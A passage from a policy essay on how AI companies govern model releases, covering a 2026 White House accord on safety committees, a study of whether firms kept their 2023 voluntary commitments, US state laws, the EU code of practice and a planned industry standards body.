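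A new committee would therefore give particular directors at these four companies a duty to read reports on dangerous models, and they could no longer easily claim that nobody had told them. But the founders of Google, Meta and SpaceX could replace directors who caused them trouble. Nvidia's directors would be more secure, since Huang owns only a small share of the company, but Nvidia mostly sells chips to the companies whose models cause the concern.

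### Did companies keep their promises of 2023?

The White House had tried something similar in 2023, when President Joe Biden's administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies on subjects such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in July 2024. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed both these commitments and the 2026 accord, but xAI signed only the accord.

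Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For each of the 16 companies, they then searched for documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. A company got a point for each indicator if the documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

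The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each scored at least 60%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The three indicators were whether a company protected its weights from hackers, had a program to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. This commitment bears most directly on who inside a company can use its models.

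Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to describe its security. A high score also doesn't prove that a promise changed what a company did. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models for danger even if it had never promised to.

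Judging by the 2023 commitments, large developers will probably be able to show that they did much of what they promised in the accord. But nobody set up a way to monitor the 2023 commitments, and more than a year later outsiders couldn't tell whether many of the companies had kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business, and include a way for the public to check them, such as a progress report after six months. The December dates make the accord more precise, but the public still has no way to check what happens inside the committee.

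### Laws that reach inside the company

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe, in their published safety frameworks, the internal governance they use to make sure staff follow the framework. Developers choose that governance themselves, but the state can fine them for not following their own frameworks. If a company writes in its framework that it will not release a model without its committee's consent, and then does so, it has broken the law.

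This gives a voluntary veto only weak legal backing. The fines are small for a large developer, and the company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. The rule may also discourage companies from mentioning a committee's powers, since a company that promises nothing about those powers can't be fined for ignoring them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's approach. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. That is a year later than the first deadlines under the accord, but companies can't opt out of these audits. An auditor can discover that managers bypassed a committee, but the audit gives the committee no new power.

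The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes into more detail about who is responsible for serious risks. It separates overseeing how a company handles those risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. A company that signs has to assign these tasks to its board, executives and staff, and give them enough resources. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with mandatory EU legislation. The code makes it harder for one executive to do all these tasks, but a company can still leave the final decision on a release to its chief executive.

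These rules regulate what a company writes down, who is responsible and who checks. None of them requires a company to let an independent committee block a release.

### Should the law require a safety committee?

Fan and Nguyen propose requiring AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee, which would change who has a say in decisions. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress similarly required large banks to have a board-level risk committee with at least one experienced risk manager. Ellul and Yerramilli's findings on banks can't show whether requiring such a committee makes a reckless bank careful.

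A law for start-ups alone would not cover Google, Meta and SpaceX. Any law would also need to settle what the accord leaves open. The committee would have to hire the auditor and receive the reports directly. The company would need the committee's agreement before releasing any model above a certain level of capability, or running one internally without safeguards. Committee members would also need protection from a founder who could vote them off the board, perhaps through fixed terms or by having an outside body choose some of them.

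That last requirement would be the most controversial, because it would take power from shareholders who hold it lawfully. Legislators who wanted to avoid a fight might require the committee but leave out the protection. Such a law would change little at the companies where one person has the most control.

One objection to any such law is that companies will comply only on paper, as certified members of Responsible Care seem to have done on pollution. A safety committee might likewise keep thorough records while approving everything. Legislators could make this harder by requiring companies to report how often the committee delayed a model or asked for more tests, though a committee could then request trivial delays to improve its figures.

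Others worry that the largest companies will use the rules against smaller competitors. AI Central argues that the signatories have in effect drafted a future law, because the accord suggests that it "may make sense to codify" its steps. Smaller developers, and those that let anyone download their models, would then have to pay for teams and audits that the large companies can easily afford. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the leading developers' safety campaign as a way to keep competitors out.

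A board committee costs little compared with training a frontier model, so this objection applies better to audits than to committees. Legislators can also exempt small companies, as California does by limiting most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The greater danger may be that the companies weaken the standards they are supposed to meet. If the six signatories define a good control and Congress adopts their definition, the committees will be judging their companies by rules those companies wrote.

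A written warning can also become evidence, as lawyers are likely to point out. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and that *The New York Times* obtained company emails, sent months before the attack, about staff members' security concerns. Employees who have seen this may tell the committee about a danger only in person, or in language their lawyers have softened. Directors may avoid questions whose answers could make them liable.

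The *Caremark* standard creates the opposite incentive, since it favors directors who make sure they hear about serious risks. Legislators could also prevent honest reports to the committee from being used in lawsuits, while leaving the company liable for the harm itself. But keeping these reports secret would make it even harder for outsiders to tell whether a committee is effective or just for show, so a regulator would probably need access to information the public couldn't see.

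### A standards body for three rivals

According to ETV Bharat, citing a report by The Information, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which could start work by early 2027. It would set practical benchmarks for the three companies' public safety promises and help them test models before release. The companies were also considering whether it should assess models itself. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI policy, to run it.

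Common benchmarks could make a veto less of a competitive disadvantage for these companies, because their committees would be more likely to delay similar models at about the same time. A committee could also refuse a release more confidently if it could point to a standard that the company's managers hadn't written.

The planned body would operate independently of government, which protects it from political pressure but leaves it without a way to punish anyone. In July, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a stronger standards body backed by the US government, which he compared to FINRA, the organization that oversees American brokers. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it to do business. A developer could leave the planned body over a strict ruling and keep selling its models.

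Meta isn't taking part, and Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Yet four days after ETV Bharat reported this, he signed an accord whose signatories promise to meet regularly to develop common standards. He told reporters afterward, "this is a start". He may have changed his mind, or he may not think attending meetings commits Meta to much. His refusal gives each of the three members a reason to keep the standards loose, because Meta could release a model while they waited.

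Other rivals could do the same. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. The task force will now communicate with the signatories through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. When Wang and colleagues wrote, its members were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the two non-signatories, Microsoft and Amazon. Nvidia and xAI, which signed the accord, weren't members then.

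### Does a common rule remove the cost of moving first?

These arrangements differ in how freely companies accept them and in whether they give anyone a veto.

| Arrangement | Degree of voluntariness | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord and its deadlines | Negotiated with an authority, after a series of incidents | None specified |
| EU code of practice | Negotiated with an authority, with a law behind it | None required |
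| California, New York and Illinois laws | Required by law | None required |
| Planned standards body | Mostly after a scandal and under threat of regulation | Not decided |
| Compulsory safety committee (proposed) | Required by law | Depends on the law |

The accord makes every signatory pay for a team, an auditor and some meetings, so having them no longer puts a company at a financial disadvantage. But the main risk of a veto is that the company may lose its lead, and the accord does little to reduce that risk because a company can comply by setting up a committee that never delays anything.

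The accord could even weaken one reason for a company to act alone, which is to earn trust by standing out. If all six companies can announce an independent committee on January 31, outsiders will find it harder to tell which have given up any control.

Some developers have asked for rules that would bind every developer. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law. A company has good reason to want such a law if it wants to be careful but fears its rivals, or if it would rather deal with one government than with several states. It's hard to tell which reason a company has until legislators propose a rule that would be expensive to follow.

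A law that made every large developer wait for its committee would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting much more than the accord does, at least among the companies it reached. It would work best if the committees used similar standards. Foreign developers would be harder to cover. American legislators could set conditions for selling a model in the United States, but they couldn't easily make DeepSeek or Alibaba wait before training or using one in China. That matters less if those companies are far behind, since a leader with a year's advantage would still be ahead after a month's delay.
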